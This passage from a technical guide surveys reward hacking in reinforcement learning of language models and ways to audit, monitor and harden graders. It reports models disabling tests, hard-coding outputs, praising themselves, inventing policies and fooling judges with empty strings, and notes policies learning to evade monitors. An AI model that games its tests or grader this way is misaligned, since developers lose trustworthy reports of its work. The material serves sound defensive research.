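Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning without this data, only two learned to cheat. Several of the other six also learned to cheat when they were first fine-tuned on it. These models almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning but began to exploit the test within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated on 96% of problems. Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to cheat even after fine-tuning on the data, so the effect of contamination varies by model.

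The share of bad examples matters as well as their number. Three smaller models, each trained on 2,000 examples, began cheating later when 5% of the examples were cheats than when 10% or 20% were. The data may also influence which exploit appears. The fine-tuned Qwen model almost always disabled the test, while a smaller model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number.

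When Khalifa and colleagues removed every cheating example before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of problems, the best result of any remedy they tried. Finding those examples required an exact check of each solution. No such check exists for open-ended answers, so a developer would have to search the data for known cheating patterns and grade it with a reference check. The propensity measurement should come after fine-tuning, on the exact checkpoint that will enter reinforcement learning.

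### Patterns that are not on the list

The calculation covers only the patterns that someone thought to include. Probably no one would have listed the usage policies that Liu's models invented, for example. Developers can widen the search by generating new faulty answers or by examining what the policy already writes.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) takes the first approach with *fuzzing*, a software-testing method that feeds a program many deliberately faulty inputs. Ray starts from tasks with known answers and alters the answers systematically, for instance by adding a contradictory result. The checker under test and a stricter one both grade each altered answer. Answers that only the first checker accepts point to a flaw in that checker.

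Ray planted realistic bugs in programs that check mathematics answers, commands to software tools, and code. The buggy checkers accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong answers, while the stricter versions accepted none. The fuzzer then kept the answers that had exposed a flaw and altered them again. After one round of this, the buggy checkers accepted every new case and the stricter versions rejected them all.

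A low false-positive rate can also be misleading. The existing tool jsonschema accepted none of 80 faulty commands, but only because it could not read any of them. A mathematics checker eliminated the false positives of a more lenient one, but it could read only 76% of the answers, compared with 90% for the lenient checker. An audit must therefore also record how many answers the grader can read and how many correct ones it accepts.

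These experiments used programs with planted bugs, and Ray did not train a language model against them. The same paired comparison should work for an LLM judge if a reference check replaces the strict program, but the reference check may share the judge's weaknesses.

The policy's own answers show which errors it is likely to make. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) sampled 16 programs per task from a small coding model before training. Zhang counted a task as leaky if some of these programs passed its three or so standard tests but failed a set of about 100 additional ones. When Zhang trained the model using the standard tests as the reward, 45.9% of the rewarded programs for leaky tasks failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1% for the other tasks.

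The audit had found where wrong rewards would occur, but those rewards did little damage. Their share did not grow over 400 steps, and the model finished only 0.2 percentage points behind one trained on the additional tests. When correct and incorrect programs in the same group both pass, they earn the same reward, so GRPO does not favour the incorrect ones. A false positive becomes dangerous when the policy can produce it more reliably than a correct answer, as with a fixed phrase that earns a reward on any problem.

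Another check is to sample answers from the starting policy and read the ones the judge scores highest. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), selecting the judge's top choice from 16 candidate programs reproduced the inflated scores seen in training. The gap between the judge's assessment and unit tests was 0.59 with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge and 0.38 with an 8-billion-parameter one. A developer can add any new kinds of manipulation in the selected answers to the list. But this check finds only text that the starting policy writes fairly often, and selecting from 16 answers optimizes against the judge much less than hundreds of training steps do.

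### Deciding what to repair

Blocking one pattern may achieve little. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected a single pattern. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, but the pattern that had originally spread first did so again because it had higher exposure. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that had originally spread first, but another replaced it and onset came only 10 and 20 steps later.

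The audit predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of these four runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the policy's answers overall, so each use of the pattern gained very little.

Repairs therefore have to continue down the ranking until no remaining pattern has high exposure. It helps to test each repair separately. In Ray's mathematics checker, requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the false-positive rate from 83% to 23%, but adding a check for contradictory answers changed nothing.

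Patterns with very high false-positive rates need attention even when the policy rarely writes them. In six runs, a second pattern took hold after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. Some of these second patterns started at only 0.9 to 1.5 rewards per step. Once most responses in a group use one exploit, another can score above the group's average only if the grader accepts it more often. In the worked example, the promised proof could later displace the claim of authority. Exposure does not predict these takeovers because it describes only the starting policy.

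An average error rate is a poor basis for choosing between graders. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted wrong answers close to the correct one. When the checker accepted such answers on only one side of the correct value, it made fewer errors at the start, but the trained models performed worse. The outcome also depends on whether a pattern tends to appear in correct work.

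Exposure compares patterns within one planned run, so developers cannot use it to identify the safest training plan. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied this question with 325 runs on programming problems, where models could cheat by writing their own tests or hard-coding the expected outputs. Models that cheated more before training did not always reach a 50% cheating rate sooner. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem also mattered.

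A simulator fitted to ten runs of a small model was used to predict when cheating would take over in a larger one. For eight new training plans, its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, whereas estimates from five real runs of each plan were off by 23.5%. Starting with easy problems made cheating take over earlier, and generating more answers per problem could do the same. Problem orders chosen with the simulator nearly doubled the time before cheating took over. The simulator needs earlier runs in which the exploit occurred and a detector that recognises it, so it is better suited to known coding exploits than to a new way of persuading a judge.

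## Telling during a run whether the score is earned

Training changes the policy that the audit measured, so developers also need to check the answers during the run. They can't rely on the reward curve, because better answers and better manipulation both raise it.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows how little one can tell from the score curve. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, they ran training once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. For reference, a panel of three frontier judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the model's answers to 300 test prompts every 25 steps. On the model's answers before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science, while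 the strong grader agreed on 92% in both.

In all four runs, the training reward was highest at or next to the last checkpoint, so it never indicated that training should stop. But under the weak grader, the panel's scores stopped improving around the middle of the run. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, followed the same pattern. The policy trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader finished at 0.316.

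### Signs in the training logs

The easiest evidence to get is already in the training logs. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on similar rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Late in their science run, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer reached the length limit. The policy's *entropy*, which measures how spread out its next-token probabilities are, averaged 0.295 over the second half of the run, compared with 0.347 in a run that used a modified reward and lost less quality.

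Longer answers and falling entropy can be misleading signs. In the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak grader, but also to 2.8 times under the strong one. Entropy often falls in healthy runs too, because reinforcement learning makes a policy more consistent. A sudden change in either is a reason to read the answers, but it doesn't show what caused the change.

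It helps to read the highest-scoring answers from late in the run beside those from the start. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) automates this comparison with a model that lists features of a run's answers that are unusual compared with control answers, then scores answers for each feature. A script can count the patterns from the audit at every step. Where a reference answer exists, the script can also search each response for that answer, as Su did. Such counts miss patterns that nobody has named, and a reader can easily overlook one that resembles good writing.

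### Runs with a planted bias

In an ordinary run, nobody knows when manipulation began, so it is hard to say how well anyone can spot it in logs. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting a flaw in the grader themselves. In their system, CHERRL, one copy of Qwen3.5-27B scores each answer against its rubric, which gives the clean reward. A second copy checks only for a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and adds 0.5 when it finds it. The policy, Qwen3-4B, learns from the sum, while the researchers track the two parts separately.

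They dated the onset to the first step at which the average bonus passed a threshold and the feature appeared in a large enough share of the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and chose the step that came up most often. The lowest bonus threshold is reached when 16% of answers earn the bonus.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset (range across thresholds) | Onset estimated by the log-reading agent |
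|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Warm closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Health questions | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| Health questions | Three-part format | not reported | none | not tested |
| Following instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Following instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
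| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
| Following instructions | Warm closing phrases | not reported | none | not tested |

The *odds ratio* in the table shows whether a feature tended to appear in successful answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. If 10% of successful answers and 17% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds ratio is (0.10/0.90) / (0.17/0.83), or about 0.54.

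Within each task, features with lower odds ratios took longer to spread. Wang and colleagues explain that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers that contain it, so a feature found mostly in poor answers gets little of this reinforcement. This trend comes from only six runs, and the odds ratio cannot be the only factor. In the two runs without hacking, the researchers suspect that the policy wrote the feature too rarely for training to reinforce it. A polite closing, for example, is unusual in an answer to a task with strict formatting instructions. This fits the audit's distinction between how often a policy writes a pattern and how much reward the pattern earns.

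Doubling the bonus to 1.0 also brought the onset for specific words on health questions forward from step 91 to step 70, while reducing the bonus to 0.3 delayed it to step 133. But the three-part format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers at all three bonus sizes, probably because Qwen3-4B had difficulty producing it. When asked directly for the format, the model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

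Self-praise is the planted feature most similar to the manipulation in real runs, and it did not take hold until after step 450. A developer who stopped checking at step 400 would have found nothing wrong in either self-praise run.

General benchmarks may not reveal the damage, even when tests of the trained skill do. The policy that learned to praise itself on health questions scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 for a policy trained with the clean judge alone. On a test of instruction following, the self-praising policy trained on that task scored 23.7 and its clean counterpart 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, the same self-praising policy scored higher than its clean counterpart, 10.5 to 8.5.

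### An agent that reads the logs

Wang and colleagues used these runs to test an agent that looks for reward hacking in training logs. The agent sees each step's prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It can read samples, count patterns, run its own analysis code and keep a list of hypotheses. The best version's estimate of when hacking began differed from the reference onset by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the three-part format, which spread so gradually that a range of onsets was plausible, and the agent's estimate fell within that range. Each run of the agent cost about five cents in model fees.

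General-purpose coding agents found hacking in all six runs but dated it less accurately, with the best off by 33 steps on average. A simpler monitor read three answers, with their reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. It missed hacking in three of the runs. Showing it the scores did not help, because a stylistic habit can look harmless until the reader compares early answers with late ones.

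The agent was less reliable at identifying the cause. In the run that rewarded specific words on health questions, it correctly noticed a recurring "feel free" closing but identified the problem as growing length. A second version placed the start of self-praise on health questions within one step, but called it a formatting template. A developer who repaired the grader based on these labels could have fixed the wrong flaw.

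The tests also leave out the two situations in which a developer would most depend on the agent. Wang and colleagues did not test it on the two clean runs, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. It worked from complete logs after training had ended, when the later answers made the pattern obvious. During a live run, it would have to recognise the pattern while it was still uncommon.

The agent's successful searches followed a method that a person can also use. It sampled the whole run coarsely, identified a suspicious pattern and measured how common it was at several checkpoints. It then searched closely around the point where the pattern started to become more common. In one failed search, an earlier version of the agent compared little more than the first and last checkpoints. It recognised the hacking but dated it to step 631 instead of step 116.

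### The policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues propose another inexpensive measure, the *self-internalization gap*, which compares the policy with itself when it can see the rubric. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sampled ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how probable the same policy considered each answer with and without the rubric in its prompt:

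$$\Delta = \text{mean}(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}})$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The policy sees the rubric when it writes the answers, so they are normally more probable with the rubric than without it, and the gap is negative. If $\ell$ is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.3 without it, the gap is −0.5, and the rubric makes a typical token about 1.6 times as probable. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it.

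In the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward, with coefficients of 0.91 to 0.97. Any two curves that rise and then flatten will correlate strongly, whatever they measure, so the timing is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Under the weak graders, the gap stalled or reversed midway through the run while the training reward kept climbing.

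The measure works because the policy writes much better answers when it can see the rubric. In medicine, even the untrained policy earned 0.75 from the panel when it saw the rubric, about twice the highest score that the policy trained with the weak grader reached without it. The answers written with the rubric stayed good throughout training, so a policy that moved closer to them was improving.

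That might not hold in every run. If a policy learned to praise itself whether or not it could see the rubric, the praise would be probable in both cases, so the gap would not reveal it. In *OPD Before RL*, the model that wrote training answers with the rubric in view probably included some claims of compliance in them. The gap also doesn't identify which answers are at fault, and measuring it requires a rubric.

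The policy's activations might give an earlier warning. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that signs of reward hacking often appear there before they appear in the final output, but the evidence comes from one benchmark and a few model families.

### A second judge

Grading answers with a stronger judge costs more but directly tests whether they are improving. In their medical run, Yang and colleagues graded answers to separate test questions every 20 steps with both the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet cost about 20 times as much, which made it too expensive to use for every training answer.

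Both scores rose at first. The second judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In the science run, the second judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues check whether the two scores diverge over time and ignore the size of the gap at any one checkpoint, because one judge may simply be stricter. A judge that always gives 20 points less has a lower curve throughout, but its strictness can't make that curve fall while the other rises.

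A second judge could still produce a false alarm if its errors changed during the run. If it unfairly marked down long answers, for example, its score would fall as the answers grew longer, even if they were improving. Yang and colleagues therefore compared the judges' verdicts on individual criteria and examined what the policy wrote. The training judge's errors were almost all in the policy's favour, and answers late in the run relied on templates. Both findings support the second judge's scores.

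Failing to detect manipulation is the greater danger. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the reference judge accepted the invented usage policies, so the score it gave rose along with the reward.

### Counting the credits that a panel rejects

A panel can also show how much of the policy's latest progress is undeserved. Mahmoud and colleagues define the *exploitation rate* as the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject:

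$$\text{exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum w \, N_t \, J_t}{\sum w \, N_t}$$

The sums run over all criteria for all test prompts, and $w$ is a criterion's weight. $N_t$ is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but did not at the previous one, and $J_t$ is 1 if every panel member rejects it. If the grader newly credits criteria with a total weight of 20, and the panel unanimously rejects 9 of these 20 units of weight, the exploitation rate is 45%.

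| Field | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader in medicine, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. More capable policies earned better scores from the panel but did not exploit the grader less.

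The trend in the rate is more informative than its level, because the rate was already 39% or higher at the first measurement under the weak grader, before the policy had much time to learn an exploit. Some criteria also become newly credited by chance, because the policy writes a different answer at each checkpoint. The rate could rise without any hacking if the criteria left after the grader has credited the easy ones are harder to judge. But the rates under the strong grader were flat, which suggests that this is not the main cause of the increase.

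Even the strong grader's rate may partly reflect the panel's own errors, because that grader agreed with human experts about as closely as the panel members did. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 judgements in each field. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel members scored between 79 and 81, and the strong grader, gpt-oss-120b, scored 80. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 and 75 in the two fields.

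The researchers then had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 undeserved credits and sorted the explanations into three groups of similar size. The examples below are invented and use a criterion that requires an answer to say that a drug lowers blood pressure and explain how.

- In 36% of cases, the grader accepted part of a requirement, such as the drug's effect without the explanation.
- In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied, such as the effect on blood pressure when the answer said only that the drug protects the heart.
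- In 29%, it accepted a loose match, such as a general discussion of blood pressure treatment.

The weak grader gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the proportion in each group was nearly the same for both graders and changed little during training. The groups describe what the grader failed to check, and GPT-5.4 was not instructed to assess whether the answer had flattered or misled the grader. An answer that falsely claimed to explain how the drug works could fall into any group. The exploitation rate therefore shows that a policy is earning undeserved credit, but someone still has to read the answers to find out whether manipulation is the reason.

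### How much a panel's agreement is worth

Three judges are much less than three times as informative as one if they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes in a panel is roughly

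$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel had about 2.2 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time instead of almost always. At the same correlation, a panel of three would have about 1.7 independent votes, and no number of extra judges would bring a panel above 2.6.

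A wider choice of models doesn't solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges amounted to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Both studies used ordinary text, so they don't measure how often judges fall for the same manipulation. In Liu's experiment, the same manipulation fooled both gpt-oss-120b, which had supplied the scores and reasoning for training the policy's judge, and GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training.

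A panel can therefore share the training grader's weakness. The exploitation rate is especially sensitive to this because it counts undeserved credit only when all three judges reject it, so a case is missed if even one judge is fooled. One judge, GPT-5.4, comes from the same company as both training graders. For these reasons, Mahmoud and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. A developer looking for manipulation should also read cases where only one judge objects.

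### When the rubric is at fault

These comparisons all assume that the rubric describes a good answer. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this assumption on the medical run with the strong grader. When the panel's three models used the rubric, they preferred the trained policy's answers to the original policy's on 85.8% of prompts. When they rated overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4%.

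On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers nearly tripled in length. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a safety warning, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The policy could therefore earn more by adding material, even if some of it was wrong. It met 60% of the safety-warning criteria, up from 26%.

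The judges without the rubric had instructions that favoured the original policy, because they were told to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. On HealthBench, whose rubrics penalise errors more heavily, the overall loss was 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the researchers' own test prompts. There was a loss on both sets of prompts, but its size depends on the rubric and on what the judges are told to value.

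This failure would not show up in the exploitation rate, because the grader and the panel can both apply the rubric correctly. Finding it requires some reference checks that don't use the rubric.

### An order of checks

A developer can combine these methods so that the cheap ones run constantly and the expensive ones run at intervals or when something looks wrong:

1. At every step, record answer length, the share of answers cut off at the limit, entropy and the frequency of each pattern from the audit.
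2. At every saved checkpoint, read some of the highest-scoring answers beside early answers to the same prompts. An agent can search the full logs for patterns that a reader might miss.
3. If the run uses rubrics, measure the self-internalization gap at the same checkpoints.
4. Every 20 to 25 steps, have a stronger judge from another model family grade a fixed set of test prompts that the policy never trains on.
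5. When the second judge's score flattens or falls, or when the cheap signs change suddenly, have a panel grade the same answers criterion by criterion.
6. Have people compare a small sample of current answers with the original policy's, without using the rubric. This tests overall quality without relying on another language model's judgement.

A developer is justified in stopping the run at once if text addressed to the grader or false claims of having done the work are spreading among the highest-scoring answers. Neither should ever earn a reward, so the developer need not wait for quality to fall. Stopping is also justified if a reference score falls over several checkpoints while the reward rises, or if the exploitation rate keeps climbing.

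A sudden jump in reward, a fall in entropy, a reversal in the self-internalization gap or a spike in the *gradient norm* (the size of the training update) is a reason to pause the run. Each can have an innocent cause, so the developer can use the pause to trace the suspicious pattern back through earlier checkpoints. If the pattern proves to be manipulation, the safest choice is to restart from a checkpoint saved before it began to rise, because the checkpoint with the best reference score may already show manipulation.

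The checks should not be part of the reward. Wong and colleagues found that policies penalised by a monitor learned to evade it. If a policy likewise learns to satisfy a reference check, that check can no longer show whether the score is earned.

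## Making the grader harder to manipulate

A developer who stops a run because of manipulation has to change something before restarting it. Repairs to the grader range from a few lines of code that clean its input to days of training against an adversary, so it makes sense to try the quick ones first. Any of them can make the grader too strict, so the developer needs to measure how many correct answers the repaired grader rejects.

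### Limiting what the grader reads

When a task has a short answer, the grader needs to see only that answer. The developer tells the policy to put its final answer between two markers, and a script passes only the text between them to the grader. If the policy claims elsewhere that it checked the result, the grader never sees that claim. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) extracts answers this way, but its policy also writes some of the criteria that the grader applies. The paper warns that the policy could choose a few trivial criteria that almost any answer meets. The policy could manipulate the grader through anything it writes that the grader reads, including text outside the answer.

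Extraction does not stop an exploit that fits between the markers, such as a lone bracket. It also helps little with an essay, because the grader has to read the whole text.

Leaving the question out of the grader's prompt can help with short answers. In the experiment from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* described earlier, this reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate for empty answers from 54% to zero on the olympiad-level problems, and from 51.4% to 4.9% on the mixed-subject questions. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B improved too, but still accepted one of the empty answers on 22% of the MATH problems. The researchers recommend this change only for mathematics, because a judge often needs the question to compare answers written in words.

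If the grader must read a long answer, the developer can separate the answer from the grader's instructions. *MetaRubric* (2026) puts the instructions in the system message and the answer in a labelled field of the next message, and tells the grader to treat all inputs as data. But the labels are only text, so a policy can imitate them, as Liu's policies did with false endings and an invented user request.

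A script can delete such imitations before the grader reads the answer. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) tested how much this kind of cleaning might achieve. They searched automatically for short strings that change a judge's verdict from no to yes, limiting the search to text that a language model would be likely to write. They then submitted a pool of these strings as answers to each problem and counted an error if the judge accepted at least one. The resulting *pooled false-positive rate* is a worst case and can be far higher than the rate for any single string.

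Excluding strings that contained role markers, unusual symbols, verdict words or references to the correct answer cut the pooled rate for Omni-Judge from 30.4% to 1.4%, but for Qwen3-30B only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary words also worked. One everyday interjection got a yes on 50% to 87% of problems, depending on the question set. Cleaning therefore works against text that imitates the prompt's format, but not against ordinary empty phrases that a judge accepts.

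Removing an answer's praise for itself is harder. A script can delete known phrases, but the policy can reword them. A second model could edit out the praise, but the policy's text might influence that model too. Deleting only the suspicious text should damage few good answers, although an answer about programming may need to include a role marker.

### Rules in the prompt and the rubric

The developer can also tell the grader what to ignore or penalise. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this when it trained Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) explains that, for qualitative tasks such as creative writing, one copy of the model compared pairs of answers from another copy against three rubrics. According to a guide to the model by the cloud company DigitalOcean, two fixed rules barred answers from opening with praise or justifying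 themselves. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues found both habits in their rubric-trained policies.

Moonshot acknowledges that its rules against unearned assurance also discourage disclaimers and hedges. An answer can therefore lose marks for admitting that it might be wrong, and the trained model may sound more certain than it should. Moonshot does not compare results with and without the rules, so it is unclear how much they helped.

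Huang, Zhuang and colleagues added a rubric that penalizes self-praise. An answer that fails it can lose the reward it earned from all the other rubrics. They report that later runs avoided the sudden jumps in reward and could continue longer.

Cancelling the reward matters because manipulation can still increase the reward after a small penalty. Suppose that a false claim of completeness earns credit for criteria worth 5 points, and a rule against such claims deducts 2 points. The policy still gains 3 points, so training keeps reinforcing the claim. But cancellation makes the grader's mistakes more harmful, because a good answer can lose its entire reward if the grader misreads one sentence.

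Another kind of rule, used in *MetaRubric*, requires the grader to cite specific evidence for every verdict and forbids credit for tone, headings or merely mentioning the right topic. Wang and Liu's experiments suggest that requiring evidence works only when the evidence should be in the answer itself.

Developers can also add criteria to the rubric during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) has a model compare two answers, look for signs that either exploits the rubric, and turn what it finds into new criteria. This can catch habits that nobody predicted. However, many of these criteria require something to be present, such as an explicit treatment of uncertainty, and a policy can satisfy them with a paragraph that merely sounds careful. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues report that policies made large gains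 on criteria that reward content but stayed flat or declined on criteria that reward leaving something out.

### Training the grader on answers it should reject

A grader trained to reject empty answers does not need instructions to do so. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* starts from the 160,000 labelled answers used to train Multi-sub RM. It picks 20,000 of these examples at random, has GPT-4o-mini answer the questions step by step, and keeps only the first sentence of each response. These sentences typically announce a plan, such as finding two sets and then their intersection, without giving a result. The paper labels them all as wrong and ensures that none matches the ten strings used for testing. It then fine-tunes two Qwen2.5 models on the original and new examples, 180,000 in total, and calls the results Master-RM.

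| Grader | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one string on one question set | Accuracy on a public test of answer checking | Accuracy on its harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before fine-tuning | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.05% | 80.2% |
| Multi-sub RM (160,000 examples) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.00% | 82.5% |
| Master-RM 7B (180,000 examples) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.45% | 84.4% |
| Master-RM 32B (180,000 examples) | 0.8% | 5.4% | 95.15% | 86.8% |

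The first three graders share the same base model, so the table shows the effect of each step separately. Training on ordinary labelled answers produced most of the improvement, and adding truncated answers removed most of the remaining errors. The labels for the ordinary answers came from Qwen2.5-72B, which accepts two thirds of empty answers. The smaller model could still learn to reject empty answers because its training examples were real attempts at the problems, which Qwen2.5-72B judges well.

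The truncated answers did little harm to ordinary grading. Compared with Multi-sub RM, the 7-billion-parameter Master-RM was half a point less accurate on the standard test and about two points more accurate on the harder one. These are overall accuracies, which could mask a small increase in rejected correct answers.

Training on truncated answers taught Master-RM to reject openings, but it hardly helped with the new kinds of string from Li and colleagues. Master-RM's pooled rates on these strings were between 2.3% and 9.6%, depending on the question set, compared with 2.3% to 10.8% for Multi-sub RM, which never saw the truncated answers. Neither grader accepted any of the strings when they followed a wrong solution instead of replacing it.

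### A wider range of bad examples

Li and colleagues then used their own strings as training data. For each judge they built 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers in untidy formats, and the other half was a mix of bare strings, realistic wrong answers, and strings placed inside plausible solutions. They compared sampling the strings without reweighting to giving equal weight to nine classes defined by surface features. The table shows pooled false-positive rates on strings they had found using other model families.

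| Judge | Before | Strings sampled as they came | Equal weight for each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 30.4% | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR (Multi-sub RM) | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

All the retrained judges in the table still accepted at least 99.9% of correct answers. That figure somewhat overstates their reliability, because the correct answers in the test had the same untidy formats as those in the training data.

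The Omni-Judge result shows why variety matters. Strings that imitate parts of a chat format dominated its training pool, and a judge trained on that pool learned little about other kinds. Some selections of strings made the judge much worse. Training on the ten strings that had worked on the most problems raised its pooled rate on unseen strings to 98.2%. With 50 strings, 41 of the last ones added came from two classes, and the rate reached 99.9%. A set of five strings reduced the rate to 1.3%, but the judge rejected one correct answer in six. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact figures may vary. Still, a developer who patches a grader with the worst exploits from the last run could make it weaker overall.

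Li and colleagues also tested the repaired judge by training policies against it, which is more direct than submitting strings. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 500 MATH problems, ten times against the original Qwen3-30B judge and ten times against the repaired one. Each run generated 8,000 answers, and they counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of them.

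Five of the ten runs against the original judge collapsed, and none of those against the repaired judge did. The average number of wrongly accepted answers fell from 655 to 42, and the share of correct answers rose from 15.4% to 19.0%, so the repair does not seem to have deprived the policy of much legitimate reward. On grade-school arithmetic, the number of collapsed runs fell from three in ten to none. The repair also worked against an exploit that was not in its training pool. Most of the original judge's errors came from accepting completely blank answers, and across both sets of problems these errors fell from 11,594 to 74 with the repaired judge.

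### Paying for an honest self-assessment

The repairs so far remove the reward for a false verification claim. A developer can also reward the policy for an accurate one. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematical proofs, where a correct final result does not show that the reasoning is sound. They had noticed that when a model wrote and assessed a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

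Their verifier lists a proof's faults and scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it is sound with minor errors, or 0 if it is fatally flawed. During its own training, the verifier earned more reward the closer its score was to a mathematician's, so it could still earn this reward by giving the right score and inventing the faults. The researchers therefore trained a *meta-verifier* to check whether the listed faults exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in its scores, although the meta-verifier itself measured this quality.

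The policy writes a proof $Y$ followed by its own analysis $Z$, which ends in a score $s'$. The verifier gives the proof a score $s$. The policy's reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\, s + 0.24\, R_Z), \qquad R_Z = (1 - |s' - s|) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output follows the required format and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$ is the meta-verifier's score for the analysis. The table gives the highest possible reward for several combinations, with the format correct and $R_{\text{meta}}$ equal to 1.

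| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A policy that has written a bad proof earns more reward by admitting it. This could matter most on hard problems. If all eight proofs in a GRPO group fail and only one comes with an honest assessment, training reinforces that one. Without the reward for honesty, training might reinforce only an exploit.

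However, the formula rewards agreement with the verifier, which can differ from honesty. If a flawed proof fools the verifier into giving it a 1, a policy that calls the proof correct earns 1.00, while one that recognises the flaw and gives itself a 0 earns at most 0.76. The meta-verifier can't correct this because the formula multiplies its score by zero in the second case. Rewarding self-assessment therefore discourages false claims that the verifier can catch but encourages those it misses.

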